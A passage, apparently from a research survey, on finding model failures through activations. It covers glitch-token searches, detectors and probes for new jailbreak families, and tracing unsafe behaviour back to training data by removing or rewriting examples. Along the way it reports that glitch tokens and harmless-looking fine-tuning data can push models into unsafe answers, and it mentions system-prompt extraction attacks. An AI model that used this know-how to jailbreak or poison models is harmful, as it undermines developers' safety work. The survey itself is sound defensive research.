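GlitchMiner leads Magikarp by about 10% on average, but which method finds more glitch tokens depends on the model and the number of tests. On Llama-3.1-8B, Magikarp was ahead after 1,000 tests but behind after 2,000. On Qwen2.5-7B, all of each method's first 1,000 candidates were glitch tokens, and Magikarp was slightly ahead after 2,000 tests. Magikarp needs less computation because it ranks the vocabulary without running the model.

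The comparison is weak evidence about similarity to known failures, because Wu and colleagues say their Magikarp baseline ranks tokens by vector length. Two of their models were from the Gemma 2 family, which has tied embeddings. If the baseline also ranked by length for those two, it did not use the ranking that Land and Bartolo recommend for models with tied embeddings.

GlitchHunter did far worse in Wu and colleagues' test than in its own evaluation. On Llama-2-7B-chat, Li and colleagues report about 1,494 correct detections and no false positives, while Wu and colleagues found 61 glitch tokens in its first 1,000 candidates. Part of the gap probably comes from different definitions of a glitch token, because a model that miscounts a token's letters may still repeat it correctly. GlitchHunter also produces an unranked set, so its first 1,000 tokens are not necessarily its best candidates.

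The length ranking missed most glitch tokens in Llama-2-7B-chat, where the 2,000 shortest vectors included only 186 of the 532 that GlitchMiner found. The model may have more than 532, so the ranking's recall was at most 35% after testing 6% of the vocabulary, compared with 92% after testing 2% in OLMo. Land and Bartolo's stricter test had confirmed only 20 tokens in Llama 2 7B, which suggests that many of the 532 fail for some reason other than a severe lack of training.

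### Training a probe on labelled tokens

*GlitchProber* (2024) is the closest method to a search with seeds and activations. It tests a small sample of the vocabulary, trains a classifier on the sample's activations in the model's intermediate layers, and uses the classifier to label the remaining tokens. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.86.

Unlike a length ranking, this requires running the model on every token, though the model does not have to generate answers. Wu and colleagues left *GlitchProber* out of the best-known comparison of glitch-token searches because it learns from labelled examples. *GlitchProber* is the glitch-token search that most resembles a search by the target model's activations.

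### Newer models and looser definitions

Glitch tokens are still common. Tang and colleagues tested every token in ten open models, including several from 2026. They counted a token as a glitch if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. On average, 14.88% of a model's vocabulary failed, whereas Land and Bartolo's stricter test typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1%. Tang and colleagues also cite user reports of glitches in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

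The definition limits the recall any ranking can achieve. Qwen3.8-27B has 248,320 tokens, so testing the top 2% means testing 4,966. The last column shows the recall if all of them were glitch tokens.

| The model fails to | Glitch tokens | Base rate | Highest possible recall at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the token | 16,884 | 6.8% | 29% |
| Repeat or spell it | 23,706 | 9.5% | 21% |
| Repeat it, spell it or count its characters | 29,451 | 11.9% | 17% |

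Land and Bartolo's 92% recall applies to the most severe failures, because their test deliberately makes repetition easy. They acknowledge that tokens the test doesn't count as failures can still cause errors in use.

Tang and colleagues used the full lists to test a repair that replaces a glitch token with other tokens that spell exactly the same text. This fixed 85.10% of the glitch tokens on average. Since the text stayed the same, the result shows that most of the failures came from how the tokenizer had split it. Tang and colleagues did not measure how well a ranking would have found these tokens.

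The failures also affect ordinary tasks. The repair raised five models' average accuracy from 45.2% to 67.8% on questions, copying and code completion involving glitch tokens. When the researchers inserted glitch tokens into harmful requests, the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of the requests before the repair and 6.1% after. *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher average unsafe rate, 96.36%, for attacks designed to exploit glitch tokens, and finds that such tokens could cause unsafe behaviour in models from other families and with other tokenizers. A developer testing a closed model could therefore start with tokens confirmed in an open one.

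Searching saves less work with glitch tokens than it would with prompts. Three short tests of every token in Qwen3.8-27B, with up to 64 tokens of output each, come to about 63 million tokens. This would take under three hours at the speed assumed earlier for an H100, though generating text is slower in practice. A developer who wants to find every glitch token can test them all. The full lists are more useful for checking how well a search method works before trying it where nobody can measure recall.

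### Why whole prompts are harder

Land and Bartolo's ranking works because tokens become severely under-trained for one main reason, and the training process explains how this affects their vectors. Jailbreaks and false answers have many causes, and there is no comparable reason to expect them all to lie in one direction. The Llama-2 result suggests that even among tokens, a ranking built around one cause can miss most of the failures.

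The seeds are also unusually good. The developer can use the vocabulary's design to list dozens of unused tokens. Unlike five failing prompts, these tokens share almost nothing except the cause of the failure.

A token's input and output vectors are also fixed after training, whereas a prompt's activations depend on all of its tokens and their order. Two tokens that are harmless on their own can form a harmful request together, which no ranking of single tokens would reveal.

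The test is also easier, because a short program can check whether a model repeats a string, without the errors that judges make about harmful or false answers. But measuring recall exactly becomes impractical once prompts are longer than one token, because there are too many to check. Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary allows about 62 billion pairs of tokens and roughly 10⁵⁴ prompts of ten tokens.

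## Whether new jailbreaks resemble old ones inside the model

A jailbreak usually applies a technique, such as a fictional setting or an unusual encoding, to get a safety-trained model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. People keep inventing new techniques, so developers would like to use known jailbreaks to find new ones.

Suppose the developer's five seeds all ask for drug recipes inside a story. The search could match them with other questions about drugs (the topic), with other stories (the wording) or with other prompts that stop the model from refusing in the same way (the mechanism). If a new technique uses a new topic and new wording, the search can find it only by matching the mechanism.

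A detection method can work on new topics and still miss new jailbreak techniques. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) separates a prompt's goal from its framing in the activations. In most cases its detector, FrameShield, lost little accuracy on new topics, meaning harmful goals that were absent from its calibration data.

### Hiding one family among ordinary prompts

The most direct test would work as follows:

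1. Collect jailbreaks from several families that work on the target model, and set one family aside.
2. Mix the set-aside family into a large corpus of ordinary prompts. Include harmless prompts with similar topics and formats, so that matching on those alone does not count as success.
3. Rank the corpus by similarity to the remaining families.
4. Count how many members of the hidden family rank near the top, then repeat with each of the other families hidden.

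If the developer hides 100 new jailbreaks among 100,000 prompts and ranks them all by similarity to old jailbreaks, the top 1,000 would contain about one new jailbreak by chance. Finding 40 would be a lift of 40, while finding one or two would mean that the old jailbreaks were no help.

No published study appears to have tested this by searching a corpus. The closest evidence comes from detectors, and it suggests that only some new jailbreak families lie near old ones inside the model.

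In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors, including MTK, which uses nearest neighbours in the target model's own activations. MTK has 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. At each layer it uses, it sorts all 1,600 by distance from a new prompt and takes the average position of the k nearest harmless ones. With k = 3, harmless references in positions 3, 5 and 6 give an average of 4.67. If the three nearest references are all harmless, the average is 2. MTK combines the averages from these layers into a score.

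The harmful references are plain requests without jailbreaks, so they include none of the techniques from the twelve jailbreak families in the test, though they may cover some of the same topics. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection. On Llama-2-7B-chat, MTK caught 96.5% of the jailbreaks, averaged over the families, but it also flagged 23.6% of harmless prompts from real users. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the figures were 93.3% and 11.6%. If jailbreaks are rare in the developer's log, these results correspond to lifts of about 4 and 8, and the developer would have to test between 12% and 24% of the log to find nearly all the jailbreaks.

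Testing fewer prompts could raise the lift, but it would also make the results less even across families. When Tehabsim and colleagues reset the thresholds using real users' prompts, the detectors missed many of the prompts in some families, including families with a high AUC. Swapping in references that improved detection of one family could also reduce detection of others. A developer with a fixed testing budget may face the same trade-off when adding seeds. The figures also count every attack prompt, whether or not it would have worked on the model.

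Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, tested whether a new attack method can be recognised as new from a model's activations. They used activations from four models and held out each of eleven attack methods in turn. For each known method, they measured how far a prompt lay from the centre of that method's activations, then calculated what share of the method's own prompts lay at least as far out. A prompt looked new if this share was small for every known method. Their two main detectors applied this test to streams of prompts, with thresholds that kept false alarms rare, and recognised 46% and 65% of the streams from held-out methods as new.

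The methods that novelty detection missed tended to lie close to a known method, so a similarity search might find attacks of this kind. The correlation between separation and detection was 0.98 across the eleven methods, partly because both are calculated from the same distances. But Qian and colleagues drew the harmful requests from two standard collections, so some of the closeness may reflect topic. They also compared attacks only with other attacks, and an attack close to a known method may be no closer to it than thousands of ordinary prompts are.

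### A direction that jailbreaks share

The best-known evidence for resemblance comes from *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024). They applied 25 types of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests and studied the most effective types on four older chat models: Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. For each type, they calculated a jailbreak vector by taking the model's mean activation on requests with the jailbreak and subtracting its mean activation on the same requests without it. They took the activations from a middle layer at the last token of the instruction. The vectors for different types all had positive cosine similarities with one another, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6.

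These cosines are weaker evidence than they seem, because every vector is computed by subtracting the average activation for the same kind of plain request. Let A and B be the average activations for two jailbreak types and P the average for plain requests. Suppose the two types are unrelated, with A, B and P mutually perpendicular and equal in length. Then (A − P) · (B − P) = |P|², and both differences have length √2|P|, so their cosine is 1/2. Two unrelated jailbreak types could therefore produce a cosine in the range that Ball and colleagues found.

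Their experiments on behaviour are more convincing. They took 20 successful jailbreaks of each type and subtracted a jailbreak vector from the activations while the model answered. Whichever vector they subtracted, at most 14% of the jailbreaks still worked on average across types, and for many vectors none did. With a random vector of the same length, 57% to 71% still worked. Even a vector built from suffixes of apparently meaningless characters stopped jailbreaks written in ordinary language. When they instead added the vectors for plain harmful requests, the models complied with 27% to 93% of the requests, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector. The types therefore share something that affects refusal.

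However, ordinary prompts may share this direction too. Subtracting any of these vectors moves the activations towards those of a plain harmful request, which the model refuses. The jailbreaks could be similar because they do not look like plain harmful requests, but neither does nearly everything else in the developer's log. Ball and colleagues also built a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. Consistent with this explanation, successful jailbreaks scored lower on it in most of the models than the same requests without a jailbreak. A search along the shared direction might therefore return mostly harmless prompts. Ball and colleagues did not rank jailbreaks against ordinary prompts, so it is unclear how serious this problem is.

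*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025) gives a different reason to expect resemblance, which is that later attacks combine skills used in earlier ones. If the activations combine in the same way, a search with seeds from several families could find these attacks. Averaging seeds from different families, which is usually a mistake, would then help, because a jailbreak halfway between two perpendicular families has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each family and 1 with their mean. But skills describe what an attack does, and a model may not represent two skills used together as the sum of each used alone.

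### Jailbreaks that carry over to similar models

Models that represent harmless text similarly tend to be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, collected ten answers from each of 20 open models to each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts (33 techniques applied to 313 requests). To compare two models, they found the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 harmless prompts in each model's activations, then divided the number of neighbours in both lists by the number in either list. If two lists share 50 prompts, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33.

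In pairs of models with a high overlap, a jailbreak's strength on one model was always a good predictor of its success on the other. Some pairs with a low overlap also had strong transfer, so strong transfer did not require similarity. Angell and colleagues then trained three models to imitate other models' answers to harmless requests. This raised the overlap, in one case from 0.28 to 0.42, and jailbreaks that worked on the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated. In *One Leak Away* (2025), probes on the activations of Llama-2-7B-chat predicted with about 75% accuracy whether a jailbreak would work on a fine-tuned version left out of the probes' training.

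A developer can use these results to choose seeds, starting with jailbreaks that worked on a similar model. But in both studies only the model was new, so the results do not show that a new jailbreak technique resembles an old one.

### Attacks left out of training

*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024) tested new techniques directly. The researchers applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, ran the prompts on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and had an automated judge label which attempts succeeded. They trained probes on the activations at the prompt's last token to predict success before the model had written anything. When the training and test data contained the same attack methods, accuracy was above 80% for three of the models and at least 70% for the other two.

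The probes did much worse on unfamiliar attacks. Kirch and colleagues left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing. The probes did consistently better only for a Mistral model without safety training. The researchers concluded that different attacks work through different features of the prompt.

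This does not contradict Ball and colleagues. They computed their vectors by comparing requests with and without a jailbreak, while Kirch and colleagues compared successful jailbreak attempts with failed ones. Jailbreaks could share a direction that distinguishes them from plain requests but does not predict which attempts will succeed.

A probe with low accuracy can also still be useful for search, because search depends only on how the probe ranks prompts. A probe might score every prompt from a new attack above its threshold, and so misclassify all the failed attempts, but still score the successful ones highest. Kirch and colleagues reported accuracy, so their results don't show how well the probes would have ranked the prompts.

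Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how well probes on four models rank malicious prompts above harmless ones, a broader task than detecting jailbreaks alone. The data came from 18 collections with about 105,000 prompts, including jailbreaks, plain harmful requests and instructions hidden in documents. When the training data included prompts from every collection, the probes reached AUCs of at least 0.996. When Fomin held out one whole collection at a time, the AUC fell to between 0.829 and 0.920.

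That is a large drop for a detector but could still be good enough for a search. On Llama-3.1-8B the AUC was 0.912. If the scores follow normal curves of equal width and malicious prompts are rare, the top 1% of the ranking would contain about a third of them, roughly 34 times as many as a random 1%. That may not hold for a particular attack, though. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of one held-out collection of malicious prompts and 42.8% of another. A probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the collection on which the Llama probe did best. The probes were also trained on tens of thousands of labelled prompts, not five seeds. A distance-based method, which is closer to a similarity search, was 5.8 percentage points less accurate than the probe.

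Some new attack families are easy to find. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports a detector for attacks that try to extract a model's hidden instructions. It caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from families left out of training, with no false alarms. These attacks all have the same goal, so matching on topic may be enough to detect them. Attacks also made up half of the test sets, a much larger share than in a real log.

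Good separation between jailbreaks and harmless prompts is weak evidence about new techniques unless the test includes a family of jailbreaks held out of training. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) found that the two separate reliably in a model's early layers, but its training and test jailbreaks came from related collections, and it leaves other attack families to future work.

### Neighbours with the same format

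Plain cosine similarity, unlike a probe, cannot discount signals that do not help separate the labelled groups. The strongest signals in the activations therefore determine which prompts are neighbours, and those signals often reflect how a prompt is written.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, showed this by rewriting harmful requests to be harmless while keeping their grammar and length. For example, they turned a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. Their probes, trained on the last layer of models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, recognised at least 98% of the original requests as harmful, but only 8% to 37% of the rewrites as harmless. When the researchers paraphrased the rewrites to change the sentence pattern too, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming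 words, such as one about killing a computer process.

Wang and colleagues then plotted the activations along the directions in which they varied most. The harmful requests and their harmless rewrites fell into the same clusters, while requests from other collections formed their own. A nearest-neighbour search starting from a harmful request would probably return its harmless rewrite before a harmful request written in another style. Most of the requests in this experiment were not jailbreaks, but Ball and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they plotted the change that each jailbreak caused in the activations. The points clustered by jailbreak type.

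Fomin measured the same tendency with cosine similarity. Activations of prompts from the same collection had an average cosine of 0.751, compared with 0.662 for prompts from different collections. For an external embedding, the figures were 0.635 and 0.545. The gap was about 0.09 in both cases, so the activations grouped prompts by source about as much as the external embedding did. A simple classifier identified a prompt's collection from its activations with 89% accuracy. When Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the collection, detection of malicious prompts became slightly worse overall, which suggests that information about a prompt's source overlaps with information about whether it is malicious.

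Jailbreaks can therefore share a direction even when their nearest neighbours don't share it. As with the failing opera questions earlier, a story-based jailbreak about drugs may be closer to a harmless story about drugs than to a list-based jailbreak about hacking, even if both jailbreaks use the same mechanism. Subtracting matched non-failures from the seeds would help in that case, but not if the new jailbreak used a different mechanism, as the results of Kirch and colleagues suggest many do.

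A model may hold more information about harmfulness than its activations show by default. When Wang and colleagues asked three models whether a prompt was harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on every collection, including those on which the probes failed. This suggests asking the model that question before reading its activations. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after each prompt to classify the input, then read the activations at the end of the instruction. They tested three newer open models on 13 collections, leaving out one collection at a time. The instruction improved the AUC in 22 of 27 combinations of model and collection, with average gains of up to about 4 percentage points per model.

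The wording of the question hardly affected the ranking. On the Llama and Gemma models, asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign". The instruction seems to make signals more alike across collections. With the instruction, the AUC of a probe tested on an unseen source rose from 0.74 to 0.93 on Gemma-4-12B. The Llama and Qwen models had little room to improve, since they already reached 0.93 and 0.96 without it.

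A developer could add the same classification instruction to every seed and every logged prompt. This takes little extra computing, but David and Fomin tested it with trained probes, not nearest neighbours. The instruction could also make all the vectors more similar, which would make centring even more important.

### Jailbreaks in real conversations

Missing new techniques tends to matter more to a developer when jailbreaks are more varied in practice. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) analysed a sample from 2.2 million conversations, including LMSYS-Chat-1M, WildChat and two public hacking events. They compared ordinary chats with successful and unsuccessful jailbreaks on twelve measures of complexity, such as length, vocabulary and how well the text compresses. The difference was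 negligible in 33 of 36 comparisons. In WildChat, the complexity of users' messages stayed about the same over time.

These results do not show that people use only a few techniques, because a hundred different techniques could all be simple. Creo and colleagues also defined jailbreaks loosely, counting a conversation as a successful jailbreak if an automated tool rated both the user's and the model's messages as toxic. This definition could include a crude joke that the model joined in with, and would exclude a polite request that produced dangerous instructions.

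*Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) measured variety more directly by sorting attacks from a red-teaming challenge into seven families. The largest family, impersonation and fictional scenarios, appeared in 696 dialogues (51.0%). People in a challenge may behave differently from ordinary users, but if a developer's log is similarly concentrated, a few seeds from the largest family could lead a search to a large share of the jailbreaks. A search that found every member of that family and nothing else would have a recall of about 50% but miss the other six families. The developer therefore needs to measure recall separately for each family.

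## Finding training examples that cause unsafe behaviour

A developer can also run the same ranking on the model's training data. The matches are then possible causes of the failure rather than inputs that trigger it. The developer can test this by removing the matches, retraining the model and checking whether the failure becomes rarer.

Removing one training example from hundreds of thousands rarely has a measurable effect, so researchers usually remove thousands at a time. They compare the resulting model with one trained after removing the same number of examples at random, because training on less data can also change a model.

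### Tracing a failure in OLMo 2

Goodfire ran this test on the failure described earlier, in which OLMo 2 7B complied with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction. The model had learned this failure, which nobody had planted, from preference pairs whose answers came from 20 language models. GPT-4o graded the answers to each prompt. The highest-graded answer became the accepted one, and another answer, chosen at random, became the rejected one.

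The test had five steps:

1. Average the 150 difference vectors from the failing prompts into one query, q.
2. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, subtract the rejected answer's activations from the accepted answer's: d = h(accepted) − h(rejected).
3. Rank the pairs by cos(q, d).
4. Remove the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeat the preference training.
5. Count harmful answers to 120 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M that combine a harmful request with a formatting instruction, with 100 answers per prompt.

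In the five top-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a crude or explicit request and the rejected answer refused. In the five lowest-ranked pairs it was the other way round. The data therefore trained the model both to comply and to refuse.

Removing the top 30,000 pairs reduced harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs reduced harmful answers by 78%, probably because the model then learned from the pairs to refuse. Swapping also lowered scores in school mathematics slightly, and both changes made the model refuse harmless requests slightly more often.

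Goodfire also counted how often each of the 20 models had written the accepted answer in a top-ranked pair. Dropping every pair that involved the four worst models reduced harmful answers by 84%. This figure is not directly comparable with the 63%, because dropping those pairs would remove about 37% of the data if all 20 models appeared equally often.

Goodfire compared its ranking by activation similarity with two others, one based on gradients and one on a language-model judge that scored the toxicity of each answer. Activation similarity worked best when Goodfire removed 30,000 pairs, but the other two worked better when it removed the fewest. One of those might therefore be a better choice for a developer who wants to delete only a few examples.

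### What each ranking costs

A gradient-based ranking estimates how much training on one example would make the failure more likely. The loss ℓ(z) is a number that falls as the model becomes more likely to give the answer in example z. Its gradient, ∇ℓ(z), shows how the loss changes with each of the model's weights. One training step on z moves the weights by −η∇ℓ(z), where η is the step size. The loss on a failing answer z′ then falls by about

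η ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z′)

If the gradients are (3, 1) and (2, 2) and η is 0.01, the loss falls by 0.08, so the failing answer becomes more likely. Influence functions correct this estimate for the curvature of the loss, usually with an approximation called EK-FAC.

Computing a gradient requires a backward pass through the model as well as a forward one, and the result has an entry for every weight that training can change. Activations need only the forward pass. Goodfire reports these costs for ranking all 378,000 pairs:

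| Ranking | Computation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Activation similarity | 12 hours on an H100 | $30 |
| Gradients | 128 hours on an H100 | $320 |
| Language-model judge | Paid interface to GPT-5-mini | $500 |

The $30 does not include the cost of finding the 150 failing prompts used to build the query. Goodfire found them by testing 8,000 requests in four ways, with 100 answers each time, and GPT-5-mini scored all 3.2 million answers. The judge ranking required scores for about 756,000 answers. At the same price per answer, scoring the 3.2 million would cost about $2,100. The gradient method used the same 150 prompts and would need the same preparation, so for a single failure the judge would be the cheapest of the three methods. Activation similarity is cheapest if the developer already has the failing prompts.

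Retraining can cost more than producing any of the rankings. In a 2026 Alignment Forum post, Rosser and Lee found that retraining took up most of the time and money in their experiments, even though they trained only a small add-on to the model.

### Looking for failures without seeds

Goodfire also tried to find out what the model had learned without first choosing a failure. It took random prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and calculated the difference between the activations for the model's answers before and after preference training. It then computed the cosine similarity between each of these differences and those of randomly chosen training pairs, and grouped prompts and pairs with similar patterns of similarity.

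Two of the groups contained harmful requests that the model had refused before preference training and complied with afterwards. In one group, the accepted answers in the training pairs were examples of compliance. In the other, they were refusals, so the model had learned the opposite of what those pairs were meant to teach. Other groups reflected formatting changes and longer greetings.

Some prompts combined a harmful request with a formatting instruction, while others were general harmful requests. Goodfire does not claim that the grouping alone would have revealed the role of the formatting instruction.

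### Behaviours that survived removal

Rosser and Lee obtained much weaker results with OLMo 3 7B. They took a version that had finished most of its training but could not yet reliably act as an assistant, and trained it on 25,000 example conversations, about 1% of the full set. They chose seven behaviours that became more common, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument, telling users that their feelings were valid, and refusing harmful requests.

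One study ranked the training examples for each behaviour separately with a judge, a probe, gradients and activation similarity, then retrained the model without the top 10% or 25%. On most behaviours, no method reliably did better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples (around 50) contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 2,500 top-ranked examples did not make the model use such wording less often.

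Refusal was the exception. Removing the examples picked by the probe or the judge made refusals rarer. A model trained only on coding problems did not learn to refuse until Rosser and Lee added the top-ranked refusal examples to its training data.

The ranking methods also worked when Rosser and Lee knew which examples were bad. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on this mixture caused emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove, and retrained.

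| Method for choosing what to remove | Bad examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.72% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| Gradients (EK-FAC) | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation similarity | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Judge reading every example | 5,837 | 0.00% |

Activation similarity did clearly better than random choice but much worse than the judge. Risky financial advice is easy to recognise in the text, which suits a judge. Activation similarity removed slightly fewer bad examples than gradients did, but left about half as much misalignment. Either the examples it removed were more influential, or the difference is partly due to chance variation between training runs.

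### Why the two studies disagree

The studies agree about refusal, the behaviour they have in common. Goodfire traced a loss of refusals, and refusal was also the behaviour Rosser and Lee could change by removing data. The studies disagree mostly about broad habits of style and tone.

Rosser and Lee suggest that the model had learned many of these habits before it was trained on the 25,000 conversations. Its earlier training included instructions and worked reasoning, so the conversations may only have prompted it to act like an assistant, which brought out the habits. Training on coding problems alone produced most of these habits, and starting the model's answers with "Okay," brought out some of them without any further training. When the researchers started from a still earlier version of OLMo 3, removing training examples worked somewhat better. In Goodfire's experiment, by contrast,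 the model refused the requests before preference training and complied afterwards, so the cause was more likely to be in the data Goodfire searched.

Preference pairs also make the search easier, because subtracting one answer's activations from the other's removes most of the effect of their shared topic. An ordinary training example has only one answer. Rosser and Lee instead measured how each example's activations differed between the model before and after training, which may be a noisier signal.

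Their small training run may also have hidden some real effects, because only 49% of the resulting model's answers were usable as an assistant's reply, compared with 98% for the published model. The judge also had unusual instructions to ignore the topic and look for indirect signs such as deference, so it may have missed some of the most direct examples.

Removal can also fail because a small part of the data is enough to teach the behaviour. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to test questions were misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the examples had about the same effect. Removing the 20% that influence functions ranked highest lowered the rate only to about 40%, while removing the lowest-ranked 20% raised it to almost 55%. These results are averages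 over 12 training runs, so they are more reliable than a single comparison. All of this data was bad, whereas Rosser and Lee used a mixture, and most of the misalignment disappeared even though the probe left 1,417 bad examples among 4,583 ordinary ones.

Changing the answers in training examples may work better than deleting the examples. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to pick 2.5% of the training examples for four small models, aiming to change how often the models declined to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the chosen examples or doubling their weight had unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in those examples so that they declined, or did not decline, consistently moved the models in the intended direction and had much more effect than rewriting random examples. This fits Goodfire's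 finding that swapping answers did more than removing pairs. But rewriting does not always work. When Rosser and Lee stripped the bold formatting from their training data, the model used bold text as often as before.

### Harmful examples and influential examples

The training examples that look most harmful do not always contribute most to unsafe behaviour. Paulo and colleagues compared influence functions with WildGuard, a classifier that scores how harmful a text is. Removing the bad career advice that WildGuard scored as most harmful made no significant difference. In a second test, where half the training data was good advice, removing examples by influence was at least as effective as removing them by WildGuard score. This was despite WildGuard separating good advice from bad almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for influence functions.

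Paulo and colleagues also tested whether one model's ranking of training examples works for another model. The influence scores of different models had correlations of mostly 0.3 to 0.6 on car advice, and some correlations were negative on career and educational advice. Scores from different training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. In retraining tests, OLMo's own ranking generally worked better for OLMo than other models' rankings did. This is some evidence for using the target model's own internals, although these rankings used gradients rather than activations. It is also a reason for developers to be cautious about reusing a list of dangerous training examples from another model.

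### Why a single seed can mislead

A single seed can produce superficial matches. In an example from Kowal and colleagues, a model recommended violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. Influence functions traced this answer to training examples with features for legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Their method, Concept Influence, replaces the failing answer with a direction v for the behaviour, such as "evil". For the same prompt, it found features for oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

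The direction can be a persona vector (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a persona vector as a difference of means that software can build from a written description of a trait. The developer can start without any known failures, but must know which trait to look for.

To screen training data before using it, the developer can compare each training answer y with y′, the model's own answer to the same prompt x:

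score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here a stands for the activations. An answer that shows the trait no more than the model already does should teach it little, so it scores near zero. This score, called the projection difference, requires the model to generate an answer for every training example. *DataShield* (2026) avoids this by using the activations at the last token of the prompt in place of a(x, y′). The simplest option, the vector filter, leaves the second term out altogether. Kowal and colleagues timed four methods on 1,000 examples:

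| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Influence functions | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

The last two figures leave out the time for computing the curvature correction.

The vector filter also did well on real conversations. Kowal and colleagues used the English part of OpenAssistant, a collection of chats written by people, to train Qwen2-7B to follow instructions. Training on all of it raised the model's score for evil answers from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave a score of 0.8, with the same ability to follow instructions. The scores were low throughout, so this is weak evidence about more serious failures.

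The fast methods did worse when the training data looked unlike the failure. Kowal and colleagues trained a model on school mathematics problems with deliberate mistakes, which can make a model behave badly in general. The vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the faulty examples, probably because mathematical mistakes have little in common with evil remarks. Gradient-based methods were more reliable here because they estimate how training on an example would change the model.

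### Planted examples are easier to find

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced RepT, a method that combines activations with a kind of gradient that takes less compute. RepT represents each example with two vectors joined end to end. The first is the activation at the last token of the prompt. The second is a gradient for the first token of the answer, which shows how the activation would have to change to make the answer more likely. RepT ranks the training examples by cosine similarity to the failing example. Using both vectors worked better than using either alone.

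In one test, the researchers hid 250 harmful examples among 4,750 ordinary ones. Depending on the model, 96.6% to 99.2% of RepT's top 250 were harmful. This is also its recall, since there were 250 to find. The lift was close to 20, the maximum at a base rate of 5%. For LESS, the gradient method that Goodfire had adapted for its comparison, only 43% to 56% of the top 100 were harmful. When training had changed all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model, RepT took 0.43 hours and LESS took 140.

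However, the harmful examples came from a different collection than the ordinary ones, so RepT may have matched them by source. A second test avoided this by adding a marker word to ordinary prompts and changing the tone of their answers. RepT again found nearly all the altered examples, but the marker word may have made them easy to match. Li and colleagues did not remove the matches and retrain, so these results show only that RepT can find planted examples. Goodfire's failure was a harder case because nobody knew in advance which pairs were responsible.

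*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that keyword search beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others, so a developer should include a keyword search in any comparison.

### Harmless-looking data that weakens safety

A judge or keyword search is least useful when nothing in the text looks wrong. In an early example, *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) studied Llama-2-7B-chat, a 2023 model. Starting from ten harmful requests with harmful answers, they searched two collections of ordinary instructions for the examples with the most similar activations. They then trained the model on the closest 100 and asked it 520 harmful questions.

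After training on 100 random examples from the first collection, Alpaca, the model gave harmful answers to 13.0% of the questions. After training on the 100 closest examples instead, it gave harmful answers to 71.0%, slightly more than after training on 100 openly harmful examples (65.8%). For the second collection, Dolly, the rate was 8.2% with random examples, 31.8% with the closest examples, and 53.3% with examples chosen by a gradient-based search.

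Many of the selected examples were lists or mathematics problems. Harmful instructions often come as lists of steps, so the search may have matched the format. A match on format would normally count as superficial, but here the matched examples did weaken the model's safety. The test also differed from removing data, since the model trained only on the 100 selected examples. They might have far less effect in a large and varied training set.

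He and colleagues also showed why matched non-failures matter. When they ranked Alpaca examples only by gradient similarity to the harmful answers, the 100 least similar examples led to harmful answers on 53.1% of the questions, compared with 46.6% for the 100 most similar. When they also subtracted each example's similarity to safe answers to the same harmful requests, the top 100 led to harmful answers on 66.5% of the questions and the bottom 100 on 3.8%.

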